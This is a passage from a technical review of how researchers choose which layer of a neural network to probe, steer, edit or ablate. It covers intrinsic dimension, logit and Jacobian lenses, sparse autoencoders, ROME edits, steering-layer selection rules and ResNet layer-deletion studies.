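| BERT | Fill in hidden words | High throughout | Intermediate |
| AIM (images) | Predict the next patch | Dip in the middle | Around the middle |
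| ViT, BEiT, DINOv2, MAE (images) | Other objectives | More even | The last |

The paper's account of Mamba is inconsistent. The main text describes Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, but the caption of the figure it cites lists both among the models that change markedly with depth.

Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence causes the compression, whether the items are words or image patches. This explanation is plausible but not established, because AIM is the only image model in the comparison trained this way, and it differs from the other four in more than its objective. The explanation also cannot account for the whole advantage of middle layers, because BERT's intermediate layers outperform its last one without a marked dip.

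Still, the dip suggests a way to choose a layer without labels. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Skean and colleagues recommended using the lowest-entropy layer in transformers that predict the next token, and reported a 5% to 10% improvement over the last layer. They also advised testing layers between 20% and 70% of the depth. The entropy rule is based on a correlation across layers, which they showed in detail for Pythia-410M. That model has only 24 layers, and two curves that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate. In BERT, different measures tracked performance best. Fine-tuning can also change the entropy curve; for example, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on mathematics had higher entropy than the original. A probe sweep is a safer way to choose a layer if even a few hundred labelled examples are available.

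### Intrinsic dimension by depth

Other researchers measured intrinsic dimension in the same middle layers and found expansion, whereas Skean and colleagues found compression. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. For example, a curved wire in a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, although each of its points has three coordinates.

A common way to estimate it, called TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i,1}$, with the distance to its second nearest, $r_{i,2}$. In many dimensions, the space around a point grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. If points are evenly spread in each neighbourhood, the best estimate from $N$ points is

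$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

If the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away, the estimate is $1/\ln 1.05$, or about 20.

Cheng and colleagues used a generalisation of this method, which compares more distant neighbours, on five language models with 32 layers each. They fed in 20-token passages from books, web text and Wikipedia and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations had 4,096 dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four models, the intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, roughly from layer 17 to 23. When the words were shuffled, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak seems to depend on meaningful text.

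They also trained probes and found that the number of tokens in the passage became harder to read around the start of the peak. Probes for syntax and meaning, such as whether two words had been swapped, reached or nearly reached their best accuracy within the peak, as did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. After that, accuracy mostly stayed level up to the last layers. The peak therefore marks roughly where such properties become readable, and a researcher who picks the single most accurate layer after it is mostly choosing based on noise.

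Later measurements broadly agree on the shape. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduces the middle peak with 100-word passages and finds a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models, whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) tests how well each layer's activations predict brain activity in fMRI scans. In Pythia-6.9B, both this score and the intrinsic dimension peak at layer 13.

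The expansion and the compression can both be real, because the two measures compare different points. Skean and colleagues' entropy describes how the tokens of one text spread out, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts. The tokens within each text could become more alike even as the texts become easier to tell apart. The fact that one measure is linear and the other isn't probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) uses a linear method on the feed-forward part of each layer, over whole collections of text, and also finds that middle layers generally need the most directions, with OLMo-2-7B a partial exception.

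However, intrinsic dimension can depend heavily on which words are sampled. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) first found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But their sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

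This happens because activations for the same word tend to cluster together. If the sample contains $m$ examples of each word and the method looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours, then for $k < m$ all of the neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate measures how that word's activations vary with context. For larger $k$, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate starts to measure variation across the vocabulary. With 10,000 examples and $k = 128$, this change begins when the sample contains about $10{,}000/128 \approx 78$ different words.

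This can distort a comparison between layers, because the same setting can measure different things in different layers. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the nearest neighbours were almost all the same word. In the last layers, that share fell to between 20% and 40% when the sample contained many different nouns. Anyone who uses an intrinsic-dimension peak to narrow down the candidates should check that the peak remains with a different $k$ and a different mix of final words.

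### Reading activations, logits and possible words

A researcher can also read information from logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, but the best depth for this is different. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three vision-language models artificial scenes of coloured shapes and ordinary photographs, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained linear probes to recover facts about the image from the activations at each layer and from the logits for the first word of the answer. They used the tuned lens to get logits from intermediate layers.

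The best activations always came from an intermediate layer, though the last layer was usually about as good. The best logits came from the final layer. Logits from intermediate layers were almost always significantly worse, which makes sense because the tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final prediction.

The number of logits also matters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results on the artificial scenes were:

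| What the probe reads | Colour of the object in question | Its size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activation at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 2 final logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contain almost no information about the object, but a few dozen more are enough to recover its colour. This result is less striking because the question often names the colour, but the probes also recovered attributes that the question did not mention. Someone without access to the activations can therefore use the final logits instead for some properties, though they work less well for the rest of the scene.

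The Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words, also works only in a limited range of depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places this range between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens returns mostly noise in earlier layers and mainly the model's next output in later ones. Within the range, the same words tend to persist over neighbouring tokens, and they include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

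These boundaries could be a product of the lens, which might fail in early layers, so the researchers looked for the lower boundary in another way. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This supports the lower boundary, although the transition is more gradual in some models.

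The range also applies only to concepts that the model could put into words. Okamoto and Sarti's probes read a dialogue partner's expertise best at layer 8 of 80, far below that range. A lens and a probe can therefore work best at different layers of the same model, so the choice of tool should come before the choice of layer.

### How the builders of feature dictionaries chose

Training a large SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, so researchers often have to choose a layer without a sweep. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the feed-forward layer's hidden activations, so training takes less compute. They also hoped it would help with features that the model spreads over several layers,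 since the stream contains the sum of what those layers have added. They picked the middle because they expected to find abstract features there, whereas they expected features near the input to mostly concern individual words and features near the output to mostly concern the next token. They did not present this expectation as the result of a comparison across all depths.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the choice of a single layer by providing SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including separate ones for the attention and feed-forward outputs. It covers only selected layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind released the SAEs so that other researchers could trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next, which they can't do with SAEs for only one middle layer. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of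 the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

For users of these suites, choosing a layer now mostly means choosing which dictionary to download. A sweep that trains one probe on the SAE features and another on the raw activations at each layer, using the same data split, is still useful. If probes at layer 20 reach 90% accuracy on the raw activations but only 75% on the features, the dictionary has lost much of the information the researcher wanted to read, and another layer's dictionary may have kept more of it.

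### When a readable property may not be used

The most common objection to choosing a layer this way is that the model may not use the information a probe reads there, as Elazar and colleagues found in BERT. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results contain a likely example. A probe can read the number of other objects in a scene, although that number is irrelevant to whether there is a blue sphere.

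One reply deals with a narrower worry, that the probe has learned the property itself and the activations deserve little of the credit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on made-up labels. Every word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be in class 3 and "run" always in class 1. The only way to do well is to memorise the words. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

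$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe for parts of speech reaches 92% accuracy at layer 6 and 90% at layer 12, while the control probe reaches 84% and 65%. Layer 6 has higher accuracy, but its selectivity, the gap between the two probes, is only 8 points, compared with 25 at layer 12. At layer 6, the probe may largely be recognizing each word and assigning its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this in ELMo, an older language model. Its first layer gave slightly better accuracy for parts of speech, but its second was substantially more selective.

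Control tasks suit properties of single words. For properties of whole texts, where each text occurs only once, the probe cannot memorise anything that would help on the test set, so a better control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Neither control tests whether the model uses the property.

For that, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output follows. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this by swapping. The model thinks of a sport, say soccer, and is about to name it. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby". The researchers compute how much of each direction the activation $h$ contains, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two numbers and leave the rest of $h$ alone:

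$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c)$$

If $c$ was $(5, 1)$, it becomes $(1, 5)$, and the model answers "Rugby".

They also used the swap to test which part of a concept's representation matters. They split the average activation for a concept into a part made up of a few lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. A probe trained on the full activation could use either part, so its accuracy would not show which one the model's answer depended on.

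This test concerns what the model outputs when asked to name something, and the remainder may well serve other purposes. In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words until the model was asked about time directly. A researcher who relied on the lens to choose a layer would have missed that the model was using the tense all along.

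## Choosing a layer to change a model's behaviour

The layer where a property is easiest to read can be a poor place to intervene, as Okamoto and Sarti's edits at layer 8 of Llama-3.3-70B showed. An edit affects the output only through the layers after it, and those layers may not respond to the direction a probe finds. Researchers first debated this in work on editing single facts.

### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

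Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that carry a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, it records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the second run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model mostly loses the answer.
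3. In the third run, it adds the same noise but restores one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.40, the effect is 0.30.

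Meng and colleagues traced about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The effect was large at the last token of the subject, where it peaked around layer 15, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Further tests suggested that the feed-forward layers caused the first peak, and the researchers concluded that those around the middle of the network store facts. They then built ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix in such a layer, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually worked, even when the question was rephrased, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

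However, a successful edit in a middle layer confirms the fact's location only if edits at other layers work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, then edited the same facts at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at that layer than a fact with a weak effect there.

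Hase and colleagues found no such relationship. For ROME edits at layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (about −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this by a fraction of a percentage point. They also tried other editing methods and versions of the editing task that resembled tracing more closely, but the tracing effect never added more than about three percentage points.

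This shows that we can't infer which layer to edit from where tracing finds a fact. The tracing results may still be correct, and the choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the researchers could only find good layers by trying edits. One likely reason is that tracing measures what the activations carry, whereas an edit adds new information to the residual stream. An edit at another layer can therefore override the old answer with a new one, wherever the old one came from.

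### Scoring layers with the output matrix

Steering changes activations instead of weights, but it also needs a layer. The usual choice is the middle of the network. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheap alternative based on the logit lens. Take a set of prompts with one-word answers, apply the model's output matrix to the activation at layer $l$, and count how often the correct word $t_i$ comes first:

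$$A(l) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(x_l^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

A steering vector should change the answer if the output matrix turns it into a higher score for the desired word. At layers where the lens already produces the right words, the difference between two groups of activations probably points towards those words too.

Billa tested whether the score predicts which concepts are steerable, using 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as Europe and Asia or round and flat, with the same prompt formats and similar numbers of examples. For each pair, Billa compared the highest score at any layer with the largest increase steering produced in the target word's probability. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Europe and Asia had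 a peak score of 0.41, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.20. Round and flat had a peak score of 0.006, and steering had almost no effect.

Part of this correlation comes from the many concepts that had a score near zero and could not be steered at all. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, although it stayed above 0.8 in the other three models. A high score also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Odd and even numbers had a peak of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B but barely responded to steering, because the output matrix turned the steering vector into high scores for thousands of unrelated words.

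Billa reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between the score and the steering effect across the layers of a model. The score and the steering effect both rise with depth, and any measure that does so would show some of this correlation. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation in Gemma-2-2B was 0.51.

In a demonstration, Billa tried to make models answer "Paris" to questions about London. Steering at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B made the model say that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris. At the middle layer, the published completions were identical to the unsteered ones. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering likewise worked at layer 13 of 16 but did nothing at layer 8.

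The demonstration shows that the middle layer can fail, but a simpler rule might have done as well as the score. The table gives the increase in the target word's probability in Gemma-2-2B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 25:

| Target word | Best layer, found by trying all | Layer with the highest score | Always layer 24 | Layer with the most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "November" | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
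| "9" | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| "Spanish" | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at the second-to-last layer comes close to the best result. The result for "Spanish" also depends on leaving out the final layer, where the score is highest but steering has almost no effect.

The last column suggests that a layer chosen for reading is a bad layer for steering, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Steering in early layers did nothing, even though the trained probes were over 93% accurate at every layer. The description suggests that each probe had to separate the target prompts from the rest. If so, only 10 of the 433 prompts for "November" were targets, and a probe that always answered "not November" would be 98% accurate.

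A more serious limit is that every answer is a single word. Adding a vector near the output is almost the same as raising that word's score, so late layers unsurprisingly work best. A change in tone or honesty has to last for a whole response and affect many different words. Billa found that a vector for declining requests worked from the middle layer onwards in a small Llama model.

### Comparing differences between prompts

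For behaviours without a single target word, several rules use the contrastive differences from which researchers build the steering vector. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure whether these differences agree. They take 500 differences per behaviour, from five pairs of opposing instructions combined with 100 questions. At each layer, they record the activations at the last token of the prompt, scale each difference to length one, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

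$$\mathcal{A}(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat{v}_i^{(l)} \cdot \hat{v}_j^{(l)}$$

A value near 1 means the differences point the same way, so their average represents most of them well. The steering vector itself comes from activations averaged over the model's responses, because that version steered better.

Robertson and colleagues search only the 15 layers with the highest alignment scores, using an optimiser to try 50 combinations of layer and strength. In tests on 20 behaviours in three models, the largest of them Llama-3.3-70B, this search needed 8.2 trials on average to reach 95% of its best result, compared with 13.7 for a search of all layers. The best result was about as good. The reduction in trials was greatest in the 70B model, where 15 layers are less than a fifth of the network.

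The restriction noticeably worsened results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, in the worst case by almost 11 points on a 100-point scale. This happened mostly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response followed different patterns across the layers. A researcher can compute both alignments before steering and widen the search if their patterns differ.

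Sometimes no layer works well. The differences may point in similar directions for the same question but in other directions when the question changes, so a single vector is a compromise between questions. Robertson and colleagues measure this by dividing the average similarity within questions by the overall similarity. Even after a long search, steering was worse when this ratio was higher, with a correlation of −0.46.

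A second rule, LayerNavigator (2025), adds two scores together. One measures how well a layer separates the positive from the negative examples along the steering direction, and the other how closely the individual differences follow that direction. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that neither score measures how far the differences spread out. Their rule treats each difference as a point and finds the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points (a minimum spanning tree). It then picks the layer whose tree is longest.

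This can reverse the ranking that alignment gives. Suppose that two layers each have three differences:

| | Differences | Alignment | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer P | (4, 0), (5, 0), (6, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
| Layer Q | (4, 3), (4, 0), (4, −3) | 0.63 | 6 |

Alignment favours layer P, where all three differences point the same way, while tree length favours layer Q, where the differences are farther apart. The published method first rescales every coordinate, a step the example leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that tree length and class separation can rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof does not show which order is better for steering.

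They compared the rules on six personality traits in five models, using questions with yes-or-no answers. With one steered layer, the average probability of the desired answer over the five models was:

| How the layer was chosen | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Best separation between positive and negative examples | 76.5% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| Longest tree | 78.0% |
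| Longest tree, with all differences scaled to length one | 79.2% |

Choosing the layer that best separates the examples was no better than choosing at random. Separation is close to what a linear probe measures, so this is further evidence against using a probe sweep to decide where to steer. The other rules did slightly better, with only small differences between them. The last rule's lead comes entirely from Qwen2.5-3B, and on the other four models it did no better than the ordinary tree rule.

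Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, some of which involved steering two or three layers at once. That count uses the better of their method's two versions in each comparison. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one, so there is little reason to prefer it to LayerNavigator in general.

### Different layers for different prompts

All of these rules choose the same layer for every prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) uses a tiny artificial model to prove that there may be no single best layer for all prompts. The model has four possible inputs and two layers where a vector can be added. For a suitable choice of weights and target behaviour, layer 1 is best for two of the inputs and layer 2 is best for the other two.

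An even simpler case, with one number per layer, shows how the layer where steering has more effect can depend on the input. Suppose the second layer computes $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1)$ and steering adds 1 to either $h_1$ or $h_2$. An input with $h_1 = 3$ gives $h_2 = 6$. Steering at layer 1 raises $h_2$ to 8, while steering at layer 2 raises it only to 7. For an input with $h_1 = -5$, steering at layer 1 has no effect on $h_2$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 \times -4)$ is still 0, but steering at layer 2 raises $h_2$ from 0 to 1.

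Gadgil and colleagues compared steering at the best fixed layer with steering at the best layer for each question. They used two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they applied seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the desired answer. The slope shows how strongly steering changes that preference. Using the best layer for each question raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

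These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers found each question's best layer by trying every layer on it. In practice, a user has to predict the layer from the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues train a small network to do this and report better results than with a fixed layer. Training the network requires labelled examples from a sweep of every layer, but choosing a good fixed layer by testing requires the same sweep.

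Nguyen and colleagues compared their tree rule with W2S-Multi, a related method that selects one or more layers for each prompt and learns from trial steering runs. W2S-Multi scored 81.3% on their personality questions and took 16 minutes, while the tree rule scored 78.9% and took 8. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of trial runs from that of choosing layers for each prompt, but it suggests that trial runs can provide information that geometry alone doesn't.

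### Sentiment and sycophancy in three models

Even for one behaviour, the best layer can differ between models of similar size. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the steering vector $v$. They used the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of a loss $L$ that is low when the model starts its answer with a suitable word:

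$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

Along directions of high curvature, a tiny change to the vector can swing the output, and the swing differs from prompt to prompt. Along flat directions, the output changes little but more consistently. For each model and task, Azizi and colleagues kept the part of the steering vector that lies in the flattest directions they had estimated, tried it at three layers, and recorded how often it pushed the model the wrong way:

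| Task | Model | Layers tried | Best layer | Relative depth | Pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Qwen2.5-7B | 7, 14, 21 | 21 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Positive sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Positive sentiment | Mistral-7B | 8, 15, 21 | 15 | 0.47 | 47% |
| Less sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Less sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 | 0.44 | 25% |
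| Less sycophancy | Mistral-7B | 19, 20, 21 | 19 | 0.59 | 59% |

Less sycophancy here means the model corrects a user's misconception instead of agreeing with it. The best layer for sentiment is three quarters of the way through Qwen but near the middle of the other two models. A layer number from a paper on one model is therefore a weak guide for another, even at the same relative depth.

The table is weaker evidence of where each behaviour is located. Each row compares only three layers, so the best layer may lie between them or outside their range. For sycophancy in Mistral, for example, the best layer was 19, the earliest one tried. In four of the six rows, steering at even the best layer pushed about half the prompts or more in the wrong direction, so "best" does not mean that steering worked.

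A bad result can also come from the vector rather than the layer. Azizi and colleagues removed the high-curvature part of ordinary steering vectors, usually 1% to 5% of their squared length, and the cleaned vectors did better in all 25 settings they tested. At layer 13 of Mistral, the sentiment score of the generated text rose from 0.67 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1. A researcher who tested only the original vector might have rejected that layer.

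### Interpretable features and steering

Researchers can also steer with a feature from an SAE, by adding the feature's direction to the activation. It is tempting to choose the layer or dictionary whose features are easiest to understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs of five types, trained on three models. For interpretability, they used an autointerpretability score based on texts instead of image captions. For steering, a language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and were fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

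$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is set to 0, so an unreadable response gets no credit even if it is full of the right concept.

The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared for those with several hundred. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but tau fell to about zero.

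They trained all SAEs for a given model on one layer near the middle, so the study does not show whether interpretability is a better guide at some depths than at others. It does suggest why the link between interpretability and steering is weak. The interpretability score tests an input-side explanation, which describes the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on the output side, or what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. A feature that responds to the word "bank" in legal documents could have a clear input-side explanation and still have no predictable effect on the output.

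Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. Few features scored high on both. High input scores tended to occur in earlier layers and high output scores in later layers. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. So a dictionary from an early layer may be better for explaining what the model has detected in a text, and one from a later layer for changing what it writes.

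You can get an output-side explanation quickly by multiplying the feature's direction by the output matrix and listing the highest-scoring words. In Billa's tests, using the output matrix gave almost no correct answers in the first 70% to 80% of the network, so a meaningless list from those layers may only show that later layers still have to transform the direction. Strengthening the feature and comparing the resulting text is slower but also works in those layers.

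### From a shortlist to a tested layer

A researcher who wants a 32-layer model to agree less readily with users' mistakes, for example, can rule out some layers using rules that take little compute, but none of these rules is reliable enough for making the final choice.

1. Write contrastive prompts and split them into three sets, one to build the vectors, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Keep paraphrases of a question in the same set.
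2. Record the differences at every layer and compute their alignment, both at the end of the prompt and over the response. Keep about 15 layers, or more if the two patterns disagree. If the goal is a single word, use the output-matrix score as well. Add the middle layer and one late layer for comparison, even if they score badly. Whole-layer deletion answers a different question and should not decide the shortlist.
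3. Steer on the second set of prompts and vary layer and strength together. With 15 layers and nine strengths there are 135 combinations, of which an optimiser may need to try about 50. If every layer is tested at the same strength, a good layer can look useless because the vector was too weak or too strong for it.
4. Rate the full responses for effect and fluency, and combine the ratings so that a failure on either one counts. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is not enough to check fluency. Very strong steering often produces repetition, and repeated text can have low perplexity. Unrelated prompts will show whether the vector also changes answers that it should leave alone.
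5. Take the best two combinations to the final set and compare them with the unsteered model, with a random vector of the same length, and with a plain instruction to correct mistakes. Report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way as well as the average effect. If 10 of 100 prompts did, the standard error of that share is three percentage points, so a rival layer with 12 is not clearly worse.

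For a factual edit, the final test set should contain rephrased questions, whose answers the edit should change, and questions about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same. If two layers do equally well, the one whose neighbouring layers also work is safer, because a small error in the choice of layer or strength will do less harm. After any fine-tuning, the researcher should repeat the final test before using the vector again.

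## Measuring how much each layer matters

A steering test shows whether researchers can change a model's output by intervening at a given layer, but not how much the unaltered model depends on that layer. To measure dependence, researchers disturb one layer at a time, usually without retraining, and record how much the output changes. The result depends on how they disturb the layer and how they measure the change.

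### Five ways to disturb a layer

Take a network with five layers and suppose that a researcher wants to know how much layer 3 matters.

| Operation | What runs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Layers 1, 2, 4, 5 | Does the network need the layer's contribution at all? |
| Swap with the next layer | Layers 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | Do layers 3 and 4 have to run in this order? |
| Reset | All five, with layer 3's weights from before training | Does the network need what layer 3 learned? |
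| Re-randomise | All five, with new random weights in layer 3 | Do the original random weights work better than any others? |
| Repeat | Layers 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | Do layers 2 and 4 do the same job as layer 3? |

Deletion is easy in a network with a residual stream, because the researcher can leave out the layer's contribution $f_l(x_{l-1})$ and pass $x_{l-1}$ straight to the next layer. This is zero ablation, because it sets the layer's contribution to zero. Belrose and colleagues, who developed the tuned lens, proposed mean ablation instead, which substitutes the layer's average contribution over many texts:

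$$x_l \leftarrow x_{l-1} + \bar{f}_l$$

Zero and mean ablation can give different results. If a layer adds nearly the same long vector to every token, zero ablation removes that vector, which the later layers received throughout training. Mean ablation keeps it and removes only the part of the layer's output that varies with the text.

Swapping two layers keeps all the weights and changes only the input each one receives. If neither layer uses what the other adds, their order makes no difference.

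Resetting a layer restores its initial random weights, while re-randomising it draws new ones. Both remove everything the layer learned, but their effects differ because the rest of the network developed around the initial weights. Both also work in networks without shortcuts, where deleting a layer is often impossible because the next layer needs an input of a different size.

### Accuracy, agreement and KL divergence

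Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Agreement is the share of inputs for which the disturbed model gives the same top answer as the intact one, right or wrong. Suppose a language model predicts 60% of tokens correctly, and deleting a layer changes 10% of its predictions. Agreement is then 90%, but accuracy could be between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of the changes break correct predictions and how many fix wrong ones.

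Neither measure picks up a change in the probabilities that leaves the top answer in place. For that, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's distribution $P$ and the disturbed model's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the intact and disturbed models' output distributions is zero if the two are identical. If the intact model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and the disturbed model gives them 55% and 45%, the top answer is the same but the divergence is 0.29. If the probabilities move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. Whether a layer looks important can therefore depend on whether we measure the divergence or check if the top answer changed.

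### Plain and residual image networks

Much of this work goes back to image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from trained ResNets, where a block is a few convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. This barely reduced accuracy, while deleting a layer from a plain network without shortcuts reduced it far more.

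They explained the difference by counting paths. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so the signal has only one path to the end, and deleting a layer cuts it. In a ResNet, the signal can pass through each block or around it. A network with $n$ blocks therefore has $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves $2^{n-1}$, or half of them.

A network can lose half of its paths with little harm because the paths do not contribute equally. Suppose each of three blocks adds a tenth of its input to the stream. An input of 1 becomes $1.1^3 = 1.331$. Deleting one block removes four of the eight paths, but the output falls only to 1.21, which is 9% less. The four removed paths contributed 0.121 together, while the path around all three blocks contributes 1 on its own. In a real network the blocks are nonlinear, so the contributions do not separate this neatly.

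Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset layers to find out which ones depend on their training. They called a layer critical if resetting or re-randomising it clearly harmed the network, and ambient if it did not. They set no fixed threshold, because in their results the two groups were far apart.

The first experiment used a small network of fully connected layers that classified handwritten digits. Re-randomising any one layer reduced the network to guessing. Resetting the first layer to its starting weights also did severe damage, but each of the other layers could be reset on its own with almost no loss of accuracy. Those layers had changed during training. The distance their weights had moved showed no obvious relation to how much a reset reduced accuracy, so a researcher can't identify the critical layers just by checking which weights moved furthest.

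In VGG networks, critical layers were also concentrated near the input, though more of the layers were sensitive. In ResNets, Zhang and colleagues found critical layers spread across the network. The first block of a stage, where the grid changes size, was often critical, perhaps because its shortcut cannot copy the activations unchanged. Most of the later blocks in a stage were ambient. Unlike the ambient layers of the digit classifier, they also withstood re-randomising, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal past them.

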